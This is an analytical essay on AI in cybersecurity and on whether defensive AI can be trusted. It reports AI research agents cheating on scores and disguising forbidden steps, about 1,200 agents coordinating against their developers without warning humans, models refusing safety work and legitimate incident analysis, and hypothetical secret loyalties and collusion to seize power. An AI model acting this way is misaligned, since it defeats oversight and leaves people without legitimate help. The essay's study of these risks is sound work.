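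In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move. He complained that almost nobody had patched the flaws, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that he couldn't know that without the data he had said was missing. The British AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Schneier's complaint about the patches was better founded. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders still couldn't check most of its numbers.

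The 90-day explanation should no longer have applied by the autumn, but the backlog had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, tracks Anthropic's public list of its open-source findings. On 2 November, Anthropic had marked 217 of the 37,966 possible flaws on the list as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, it had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

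The number of duplicates, flaws that somebody else had already reported, rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same eight weeks. A duplicate may be good news if the other finder got the flaw fixed. But it also means other people can find the flaws Mythos finds, and some of those people may not report them.

Garrity's description of these results as a staggering failure is too harsh. He himself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work, twice the number of fixes on its list, and Mozilla made more fixes to one version of Firefox than the whole list contains. Most of the list's 37,966 entries are unchecked reports from a model. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Anthropic described human checking as its bottleneck, with about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws reviewed.

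In October Anthropic launched a scanner for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to the projects' maintainers. By early November the maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had 34 published reports from it. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed nine. One project is a small sample, but at most 15 of those 34 reports were real flaws, whereas Anthropic claims 94.2 per cent accuracy for the reviewed findings on its list.

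Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. When fixing their own code, they didn't have to persuade volunteer maintainers or follow a disclosure process.

In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) promised a gradual shift from finding flaws to fixing them. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that patching is especially hard for infrastructure providers, and that nobody yet knows how much organisations with little money will benefit.

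Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos within six to twelve months. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute estimated, an open-weight model would have caught up with Mythos between August and early November. Defenders with early access had a head start, but the maintainers of most open-source software couldn't use it in time.

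### What attackers actually exploit

Finding a flaw helps an attacker only if the flaw is worth using, and most aren't. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* reports Google's counts of new and exploited flaws, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives similar counts. Verizon and the credit-rating company Moody's measured repairs. Tenable's *key findings from the verizon dbir 2026* covers Verizon's annual report on data breaches, and Infosecurity Magazine covers the Moody's study.

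| Counted by | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New CVE entries per month | January to August 2026 | Rose from 5,045 to 10,740 |
| Google | Flaws seen in real attacks | January to August 2026 | 141, or 0.23% of new entries |
| VulnCheck | Flaws with their first evidence of exploitation | First half of 2026 | 495, equal to 1.4% of new entries |
| VulnCheck | AI-found flaws that attackers exploited | First half of 2026 | 14 of 1,061, or 1.3% |
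| Verizon | Known exploited flaws that organisations successfully fixed | 2026 report | 26% |
| Moody's | Median time to patch a known exploited flaw | Flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026 | 87 days |
| Moody's | Median time to patch other flaws | Same | 107 days |

The low percentage of flaws that are exploited is limited reassurance, because it would also fall if AI added thousands of flaws to the catalogue that nobody would bother to attack. The number of exploited flaws matters more. By Google's count, it rose from about 11 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026, an increase of about two-thirds from a small base.

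Google's and VulnCheck's estimates of the share of flaws exploited differ by a factor of six because the two keep different lists. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in six months, while Google recorded 141 in eight months. VulnCheck's list also includes older flaws that attackers first exploited this year, so its 1.4 per cent isn't the share of new flaws that attackers exploited.

VulnCheck's comparison within its own data is more useful. Attackers exploited 1.3 per cent of AI-found flaws, almost the same as the overall rate, which suggests that these flaws are neither unusually dangerous nor useless to attackers. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Many of the flaws were also new, and attackers may exploit them later. Most importantly, the count covers only flaws that people found with AI and then disclosed. An attacker who finds a flaw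 with AI has good reason to keep it secret, and investigators who later discover the attack may not know how the attacker found the flaw.

Google's analysts think AI-found flaws are more serious than average. Half of these flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. The analysts suggest this is largely because researchers aim AI at the most sensitive programs. An AI research agent found one such flaw in a product that companies use for remote access. A group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups had started using it by the end of the week.

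Garrity concluded in July that the best AI models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The evidence for the first half of the year supports him, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* presents it. But attackers can also exploit flaws that are already public. Google's analysts attribute most of the growth in exploitation to such flaws, and they think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and published descriptions into working attacks. If so, AI helps attackers most in the weeks after a patch is available but before defenders install it.

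Better discovery also gives defenders more flaws to patch. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June update, a record at the time, and then 622 in July, according to CyberScoop. Verizon found that organisations had nearly 50 per cent more known exploited flaws to patch in 2025 than the year before, and they were already failing to fix most of them.

### One day or eighty days

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the website Zero Day Clock puts the average time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed exploitation at one day in 2026, down from a week in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* gives a median of 80 days, down from 120. Both figures are supposed to measure how long defenders have before a flaw is exploited. They differ so much mainly because exploitation times are extremely uneven.

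Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws for the first time this spring, and they do so 0, 0, 1, 3, 60, 100, 250, 400, 900 and 1,500 days after the flaws were published. The median delay is 80 days and the average is 321 days. If a dataset includes only the four flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, the average delay is one day, even though the attacks are the same.

VulnCheck includes every flaw added to its list during the half-year, even old ones. A dataset that groups flaws by publication year will give a much shorter time to first attack for 2026, because a flaw published this year can't yet have gone two years before being attacked. The 2026 figure would rise as slower attacks came in. Datasets can also differ in how they count flaws that attackers were using before publication, and in what counts as evidence of an attack.

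VulnCheck and the Zero Day Clock both report that attackers are taking less time to exploit flaws after publication. The clock's forecast of one minute for 2027 seems doubtful, because the average would have to fall by a factor of 1,440 in a year after falling by a factor of seven the year before. But attackers can sometimes move very quickly. The first reported attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after its publication in October 2026, and Amazon had detected one four days before publication.

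VulnCheck's figures also give a rough measure of the benefit of faster patching. Attackers had exploited about 23 per cent of the flaws on its list by the day of publication, roughly 40 per cent within a month and half within 80 days. An organisation that installed every patch on the day of publication would therefore have been ahead of the first attack on about three-quarters of these flaws, compared with half if it took 80 days. This would be a big improvement, but installing patches faster cannot help with the remaining quarter. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, while the typical organisation takes 87 days, according to Moody's.

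An organisation that is slower than the first attacker anywhere in the world won't necessarily be attacked. Most organisations used to escape because attackers had limited time and chose other targets. AI lets attackers go after everybody with little effort.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent spent a weekend inside internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that OpenAI later traced the activity to its own models, which it was testing with some safeguards turned off. Hugging Face didn't know this when it responded.

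Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the warning signs and exposing the intrusion. Investigators then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, identified the passwords and access keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours, when it would usually take days.

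The investigators first tried leading commercial models, which refused to do the work. Analysing an attack means showing the model many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish that from preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model. Running it on the company's own machines also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the records to an outside provider.

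Another security specialist, Jacob Krell, had the same problem. He told SC Media that he still used an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attacks. Two cases don't establish how often this happens, but the problem is hard to avoid, because a provider that lets through every request from a self-described investigator will also let through criminals who claim to be investigators. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified security professionals less restricted access, but it only helps companies that applied before they discovered an intruder.

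Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before they need it. This is a better argument for open-weight models than LeCun's, because it rests on something defenders can't do with a closed model. It doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

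The defence partly succeeded. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When Hugging Face published its account, it had found no sign of tampering with its public models but was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alert took longer to reach anyone on the weekend of the attack.

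### Nineteen minutes and nineteen hours

Slow human response did more harm at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose staff are mostly volunteers who look for flaws in other people's software and warn the owners. On 21 September 2026, attackers used an AI agent to break into the institute's systems and copy data. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes the institute as calling the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent interfered with its own work, and it explained its actions so thoroughly in its code comments that the investigators could easily follow them.

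The security company Symantec worked out the timing from the institute's report. It took 19 minutes to detect the attack, another 19 hours before anyone began to respond, and nine more hours to contain it. Detection took about 1 per cent of the total, so the attack would still have lasted 28 hours if an AI had noticed the intruder immediately.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed other attacks and found that the median time between commands fell from 23.9 seconds with a human attacker to 1.4 seconds once an agent took over (cited in Lahousse, 2026, *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*). At those speeds, a human working without a break could enter about 2,900 commands in 19 hours, and an agent about 49,000.

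Letting a defensive AI respond on its own risks another outage like CrowdStrike's. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that the obstacles to automated defence are mostly organisational, not technical, and that it "might struggle to keep up" as a result. He wants organisations to identify the least risky defensive actions and automate those first. Often the AI's role in these is only to advise a person. Advice wouldn't have shortened the 19 hours in the Dutch case unless somebody was there to act on it.

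Some defences don't depend on staff responding to an attack. The institute had divided its network into separate parts, which kept the intruder from getting further while nobody was responding. Dick O'Brien, a Symantec analyst, recommends more such measures, including blocking every program that the owner hasn't approved and giving each user and AI agent only the access it needs. He thinks organisations should assume that attackers will get in, and measure how quickly they can limit the damage instead of how quickly they patch.

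### Stronger attackers and stronger defenders

Attacks like the Dutch one were no longer rare by November. That month the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program made for security testing that lets a language model carry out most of a break-in. According to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. Lahousse reports that state-backed groups also use ARTEX, and that the Dutch institute identified it as the program used in its own break-in. Germany's cybersecurity agency warned that such tools can attack largely on their own even with freely available models, which limits how much a company can do to prevent these attacks by withholding its best model.

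These agents are fast and cheap, but they mostly aren't inventive. The NCSC found that ARTEX attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* covers a speech by the NCSC's head, Richard Horne. He said that AI hasn't created new ways to attack, but lets attackers find long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale. One criminal's agent attacked 19,979 installations of the same business program and gained control of 1,093 without using any unknown flaws. By the criminal's own accounts, the AI cost about $27, or 2.5 cents per successful attack.

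Eye Security, a Dutch security company, concluded that AI agents take advantage of missing or weak protections but don't break the ones that are in place. If that's right, most organisations could stop today's agents with measures security staff have recommended for years. But those measures can't be relied on to stop far stronger AI. Mythos has already found serious flaws in carefully maintained software, including an encryption library that billions of devices use, so attackers with comparable models won't need weak passwords for long.

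Investigators can also only study attacks that somebody noticed. The agent at the Dutch institute was noisy and careless, and the defenders still needed 28 hours to stop it. Nobody knows how many quieter agents have gone undetected, and a more capable agent would presumably be quieter.

Stronger AI would help defenders with much of the work that now slows them down. It could check reports, test patches and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of error. The benefit would depend on who has to install the results. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos finds, and Moody's puts the median time to install a patch at 87 days. The total wait is roughly 100 days, so an AI that wrote perfect patches instantly would shorten it by only about a seventh. The gain would be much larger for a browser that updates itself, but might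 be close to nothing for a water company that can't switch off its pumps.

The harm in all these cases was also recoverable. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its passwords because it still controlled them, and the Dutch institute could spend a day containing an intruder because the delay didn't destroy it. An AI that could lock defenders out of their own systems, or do permanent damage within a few hours, would not leave them the time to recover that both organisations had.

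## Whether defensive AI can be relied on

When Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the break-in it suffered in July, it had to trust them to report what they found. Every plan to stop hostile AI with defensive AI requires the same kind of trust, usually with far more at stake. But companies train defensive AI with much the same methods as other models, and those methods have produced models that cheat in training and conceal their reasoning.

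### The circularity argument

Defensive AI seems least dependable when nobody can reliably align powerful AI, which is also when people would need it most. A defender would probably need to be about as capable as the misaligned AI it is meant to stop, so if nobody can reliably align an AI that capable, nobody can rely on the defender either. If developers did know how to align such an AI, there would be fewer misaligned ones to defend against.

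The argument is weak when the threat is misuse, because if terrorists can get an AI to follow their orders, the police can too. It is also weak if alignment is possible but expensive and one careless company skips it, because the careful companies' defensive AIs would still work. LeCun's good AIs could police hostile ones in both cases, but not if nobody could align an AI.

Developers can test a defender before they depend on it. But if a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a defender that makes 10,000 decisions a day would fail about 30 times a day. Even that figure holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

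One hope of escaping the circle is to go in small steps. People align a modest AI, which helps them align a slightly stronger one, and so on. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success and any failure carries forward, ten steps have about a 60 per cent chance of ending with an aligned AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe three ways this process could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. People and AI together might find no way to align the next model, though they would at least know they had failed. Or, even if the AI had no bad intentions, the research might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI noticed, and developers would confidently build a misaligned successor.

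### A weaker or narrower defender

The best reply to the circularity argument is that a defender may not have to be as capable as the attacker. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that only a highly capable AI could have found, and it will reject a false proof whether or not the AI was honest. An AI that looks for signs of disease in wastewater data doesn't need to understand people or make long plans, so it has fewer ways to go wrong. Defenders can also use limited AI to prepare before a stronger attacker exists, for instance by rewriting vulnerable software.

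Checking an AI's work with a simple program works best where someone can state exactly what counts as success. Such a program can't check whether a military plan is wise or whether a new training method will make the next model honest. Yudkowsky's claim that there is no "pivotal weak act" also applies to using a weak AI to stop every dangerous project in the world, which is a much bigger job than protecting one hospital or water supply.

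There is now some evidence that AI can help make other AI safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents ten common faults to reduce in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read existing research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

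The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own, which is a more informative result.

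In the experiment closest to the hope of going in small steps, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours making training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. On an audit covering the ten faults, training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is therefore little evidence of whether people could use an AI they trust to align a far more capable one.

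Such results may not carry over to production models. *Alignment and Control* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the ability that is normally lost with a weak teacher. When the researchers applied the agents' method to a production model, its score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance.

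The agents that were supposed to reduce cheating and deception sometimes cheated themselves. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, though a few tried to disguise a forbidden step. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might have tampered with the scoring.

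### Work that nobody can score

All ten faults came with tests that gave the agents a score to improve. Much of alignment research has no such test, and AI does much worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between two proposals for safety research with those of experienced researchers, on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so the skills those tests measure may do little to improve a model's judgement of safety research.

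The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 77 per cent after Baig and colleagues let them talk and then kept only confident ratings and pairs with a clear difference in score. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a hard and noisy test.

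*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a much larger scale. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only work published through 2025, and the researchers compared them with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents found the directions people were pursuing but were much worse at arriving at the specific approaches people chose. This comparison measures how closely the proposals resemble human work more than how good they are, since an AI with better ideas than the whole field would also score badly.

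If AI produces safety research faster than people can judge it, and can't judge it well itself, errors of the kind Bowkis and his colleagues describe could easily go unnoticed. Sabotage seems a less immediate problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. Two of the models, both Claude 4.5 models, often refused to do the safety work at all, but when a model refuses, its owner at least knows that the work isn't done.

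### Shared faults

Naam wants rival companies' AI models to check one another's work. These checks help less if the models make the same mistakes.

In an experiment described by MINT Research, Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues tested this on models with harmless planted quirks, a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. They then built detectors, which are language models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One detector was built on an ordinary model and one on a model with each quirk. The table gives the approximate share of cases in which each detector found the quirk, in the setting where the detectors worked best.

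| Detector built on | Found the food quirk | Found the submarine quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 65% | 69% |
| Model with the food quirk | 19% | 70% |
| Model with the submarine quirk | 57% | 3% |

Each detector worked well except on its own quirk. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on a model's activity learns to ignore whatever is always there. If every training example includes a fixation on submarines, the detector never learns to report it. They saw a weaker version of this pattern in 20 larger models that each kept a secret word.

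These were small models with strong, artificial quirks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real defenders. But companies may have a harder time than the researchers did, because they can't always start from an ordinary model. If a fault arises early in training, every later version has it, and so does any detector built on one of them.

As with layers of computer security, adding more checkers helps much less if they share a weakness. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of attacks, and half of those misses come from a blind spot they all share. Two checkers together then miss about 5.3 per cent of attacks, instead of the 1 per cent they would miss if they were independent, and a hundred checkers still miss 5 per cent.

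Using different companies' models should help, but less than if the models were independent, because the companies train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. Automated research could make their defences even more alike. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique.

### Whether separate AIs would collude

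Checkers with different faults would still be useless if they worked together against people. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can prevent this. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) rejects the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He restates the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, proposing that different AI systems draft plans, criticise them, carry them out and report on progress, while people choose among the plans. No single system has to be trustworthy, because the others have different jobs and a reason to expose its mistakes.

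Drexler thinks collusion is easy when the AIs are few and similar, can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can carry out a plot without all of them taking part. He would reverse each of these conditions. Suppose 20 AIs notice that a plan is sabotaged, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of them reports it. If they are copies that all decide the same way, the chance is 90 per cent.

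Yudkowsky answers that AIs much cleverer than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating, even if their goals weren't similar. Suppose two AIs each want to control the future for unrelated purposes, and each values control at 1 and anything else at 0. If they overpower people together and then toss a coin for control, the deal is worth 0.5 to each. If they stay obedient and people later switch them off, they get 0. If their goals are exact opposites, each values the other's victory at −1, so the coin toss is worth 0 on average and the deal gains them nothing. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train AIs precisely enough to give them exactly opposite goals.

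People might do better to reward an AI for exposing the plot. If the reward were worth 0.1 to the AI, a successful plot 0.5 and a failed one nothing, reporting would be the better choice unless the plot's chance of success were above 20 per cent. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep that chance low. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to raise it by predicting one another's reasoning, which would let them cooperate even if they can't talk. He thinks people couldn't join them because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough.

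Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asks how they would stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler would have the weaker AIs design defences and practise against simulated attacks, so that people could build those defences on a large scale before stronger AI arrived. Yudkowsky also objects to having AIs spy on one another, because they would have to become good at reasoning about minds and deception. He would rather have an AI that thinks only about one engineering problem.

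Drexler rightly points out that he claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of others that fail don't refute him. But companies would have to choose an arrangement that works and keep using it, when it is often cheaper to run thousands of copies of one model. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately coordinated with one another, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found no attempt by any of them to warn a human. Nearly all were instances of the same research model with similar tasks, so Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion were mostly absent. The incident is therefore weak evidence against his design, but it is strong evidence that AIs can coordinate against their developers' wishes without being superintelligent.

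The investigators also had to rely on an AI that might have shared the agents' faults. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called it "very credulous", according to the Indian Express. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, that copy suggested that the first might have made the action sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved it.

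Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. Their finding that no agent tried to warn a human also came from an AI search of the records, though they checked some of the results themselves. Without AI, they could not have done the investigation in the time they had. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage their work, but he doubts investigators will be able to say the same of future models.

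## Whose values the defending AI would serve

Suppose developers solved these problems and could build a defensive AI that reliably did what its principal wanted. Everyone else would still depend on what the principal wanted. The objection to the claim that good AI will beat bad AI runs as follows:

1. An aligned AI tries to do what its principal intends.
2. Principals disagree about what is good, many are unsure, and some intend harm.
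3. When AIs with different principals fight, the stronger one usually wins.
4. Strength comes from chips, money, skill and timing, which good aims don't supply.
5. So "good AI will win" is no more certain than "good people will win".

Gabriel (2020) supports the second step in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, arguing that people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, so an AI that follows them perfectly may still do terrible things. Mateusz makes a related point about the race between the United States and China in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. People who want America to race usually argue that it can win a decisive strategic advantage, and assume that its victory would be good. Mateusz treats these as separate claims, because evidence that a country can win doesn't show that its victory would be good.

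If there is an 80 per cent chance that people with good aims are the stronger side, and a 90 per cent chance that their AI is aligned, the chance that they win with aligned AI is 72 per cent. Better alignment could raise this to at most 80 per cent.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. LeCun expects well-intentioned people to have more money and talent. Good aims do bring some strength, because people work more willingly for leaders they trust, while a dictator has to spend a lot on watching his own generals. But leaders would need much less cooperation if AI replaced their workers and soldiers, so the link between good aims and strength may be weakest when AI is most powerful.

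### Disagreement

Suppose three equally large groups share a defensive AI and have to decide what it may do about computers that seem to be running a hostile AI. A "strike" policy has it shut them down immediately, wherever they are. A "warrant" policy requires it to get a judge's approval first. A "home" policy has it protect its owners' computers and never touch anybody else's.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
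|---|---|---|---|
| Fears hostile AI most | Strike | Warrant | Home |
| Fears abuse of the defender most | Warrant | Home | Strike |
| Dislikes intrusion, but dislikes slow intrusion more | Home | Strike | Warrant |

Two groups prefer strike to warrant, two prefer warrant to home, and two prefer home to strike. Whichever policy they adopt, two-thirds of the people would rather switch to one of the others. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the groups vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

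The counting method can matter just as much. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, a method that breaks a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, ignores that 12–11 result, so B wins. Political scientists take all three methods seriously, and each produces a different winner.

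No method of combining people's rankings would remove the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can meet all of these conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. It has to work for any set of rankings and always produce a consistent order. If everybody prefers A to B, it has to rank A above B. Its ranking of A and B can depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a fair method has to relax the last condition, which leaves plenty of usable methods. But somebody has to pick one, and people who can guess the results will disagree about which to pick.

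AI companies already combine many people's judgements, though they seldom treat this as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, this method assumes a single correct standard behind everyone's judgements and treats disagreement as noise. Constitutional AI instead has a language model judge answers against written principles, but somebody has to write those principles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably lack properties that people want in a fair vote.

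Finding the true moral theory might not end the disagreement either. Gabriel thinks that even someone who had found it probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building an AI around the theory would then mean imposing it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination if the AI were powerful.

### Moral uncertainty

Even a single principal may not know what is right. Philosophers have proposed ways to act under moral uncertainty, but these methods can lead to different actions in an emergency.

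Suppose a hostile AI is spreading through a country's computers, and the defensive AI can stop it only by cutting off the electricity. The blackout would kill 100 hospital patients. Leaving the power on carries a one-in-ten-million chance that the hostile AI kills all eight billion people on Earth, which is 800 deaths on average. The principal is unsure which of two moral views is right. On the first, only the number of deaths matters, so the blackout is better by 700 lives. On the second, the defender must not kill bystanders, and deaths it fails to prevent don't count against it.

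One method is to maximise expected moral value, which means scoring each option under each view and weighting the scores by how likely the principal thinks each view is to be true. If the principal gives the first view a 20 per cent chance, and killing one person is as bad as failing to save one, the blackout scores

0.2 × 700 − 0.8 × 100 = +60

and the AI should cut the power. If killing one person is as bad as failing to save two, the score is

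0.2 × 700 − 0.8 × 200 = −20

and the AI should leave it on. Neither view contains an exchange rate between the two kinds of wrong, so the principal has to invent one, and in this case it decides the matter.

Bostrom proposed an alternative in 2009, the moral parliament. The principal imagines an assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to its chance of being true, and does what the delegates would agree on. Here 80 of 100 delegates would vote against the blackout, whatever the exchange rate. The delegates can also bargain, so the 20 who favour the blackout might offer their votes on a later question in return for a compromise now, such as cutting the power once the hospitals have their generators running.

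| Chance the principal gives to the view that only the number of deaths matters | Expected moral value, if killing is as bad as failing to save one | Expected moral value, if killing is as bad as failing to save two | Simple vote in a moral parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cut the power | Leave it on | Leave it on |
| 60% | Cut the power | Cut the power | Cut the power |

Expected moral value can also be dominated by an unlikely view with enormous stakes. If the first view also counts future people, and the blackout saves a million lives on average instead of 700, expected moral value favors the blackout even if the principal gives this view only a one in a thousand chance of being right. In a parliament, the view would get one delegate in a thousand and lose the vote. That makes a parliament safer for a powerful defender to use, because a speculative argument about the distant future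 couldn't by itself justify killing people. The parliament could also ignore a minority view that turned out to be right. Bargaining helps with that, but only if the delegates have something to trade and the AI has time to work out a deal during the emergency.

Neither method resolves disagreement about how likely each view is. A principal who gives the first view a 60 per cent chance would cut the power under either method, while one who gives it 20 per cent would usually leave it on. Gabriel notes that people who use the parliamentary model would still have to convince others who assign different, equally reasonable probabilities.

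### Principals with bad aims

Some principals want power for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, because AI could replace most of the people who might otherwise refuse to take part.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might train systems with a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every test and later follow his orders instead of the army's. Or a few insiders might keep the best AI to themselves and use it for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

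A defensive AI would be an unusually good tool for a coup. It would need access to a country's networks to protect them, and permission to act without human approval so that it could respond within minutes. Whoever secretly controlled it could lock ministers out of their computers and describe this as a response to an attack.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observed that if AIs took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person power, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also thought such a coup would make it easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily have people oversee it at the same time. Solving alignment would remove that danger, but it would also make the coup more likely to succeed.

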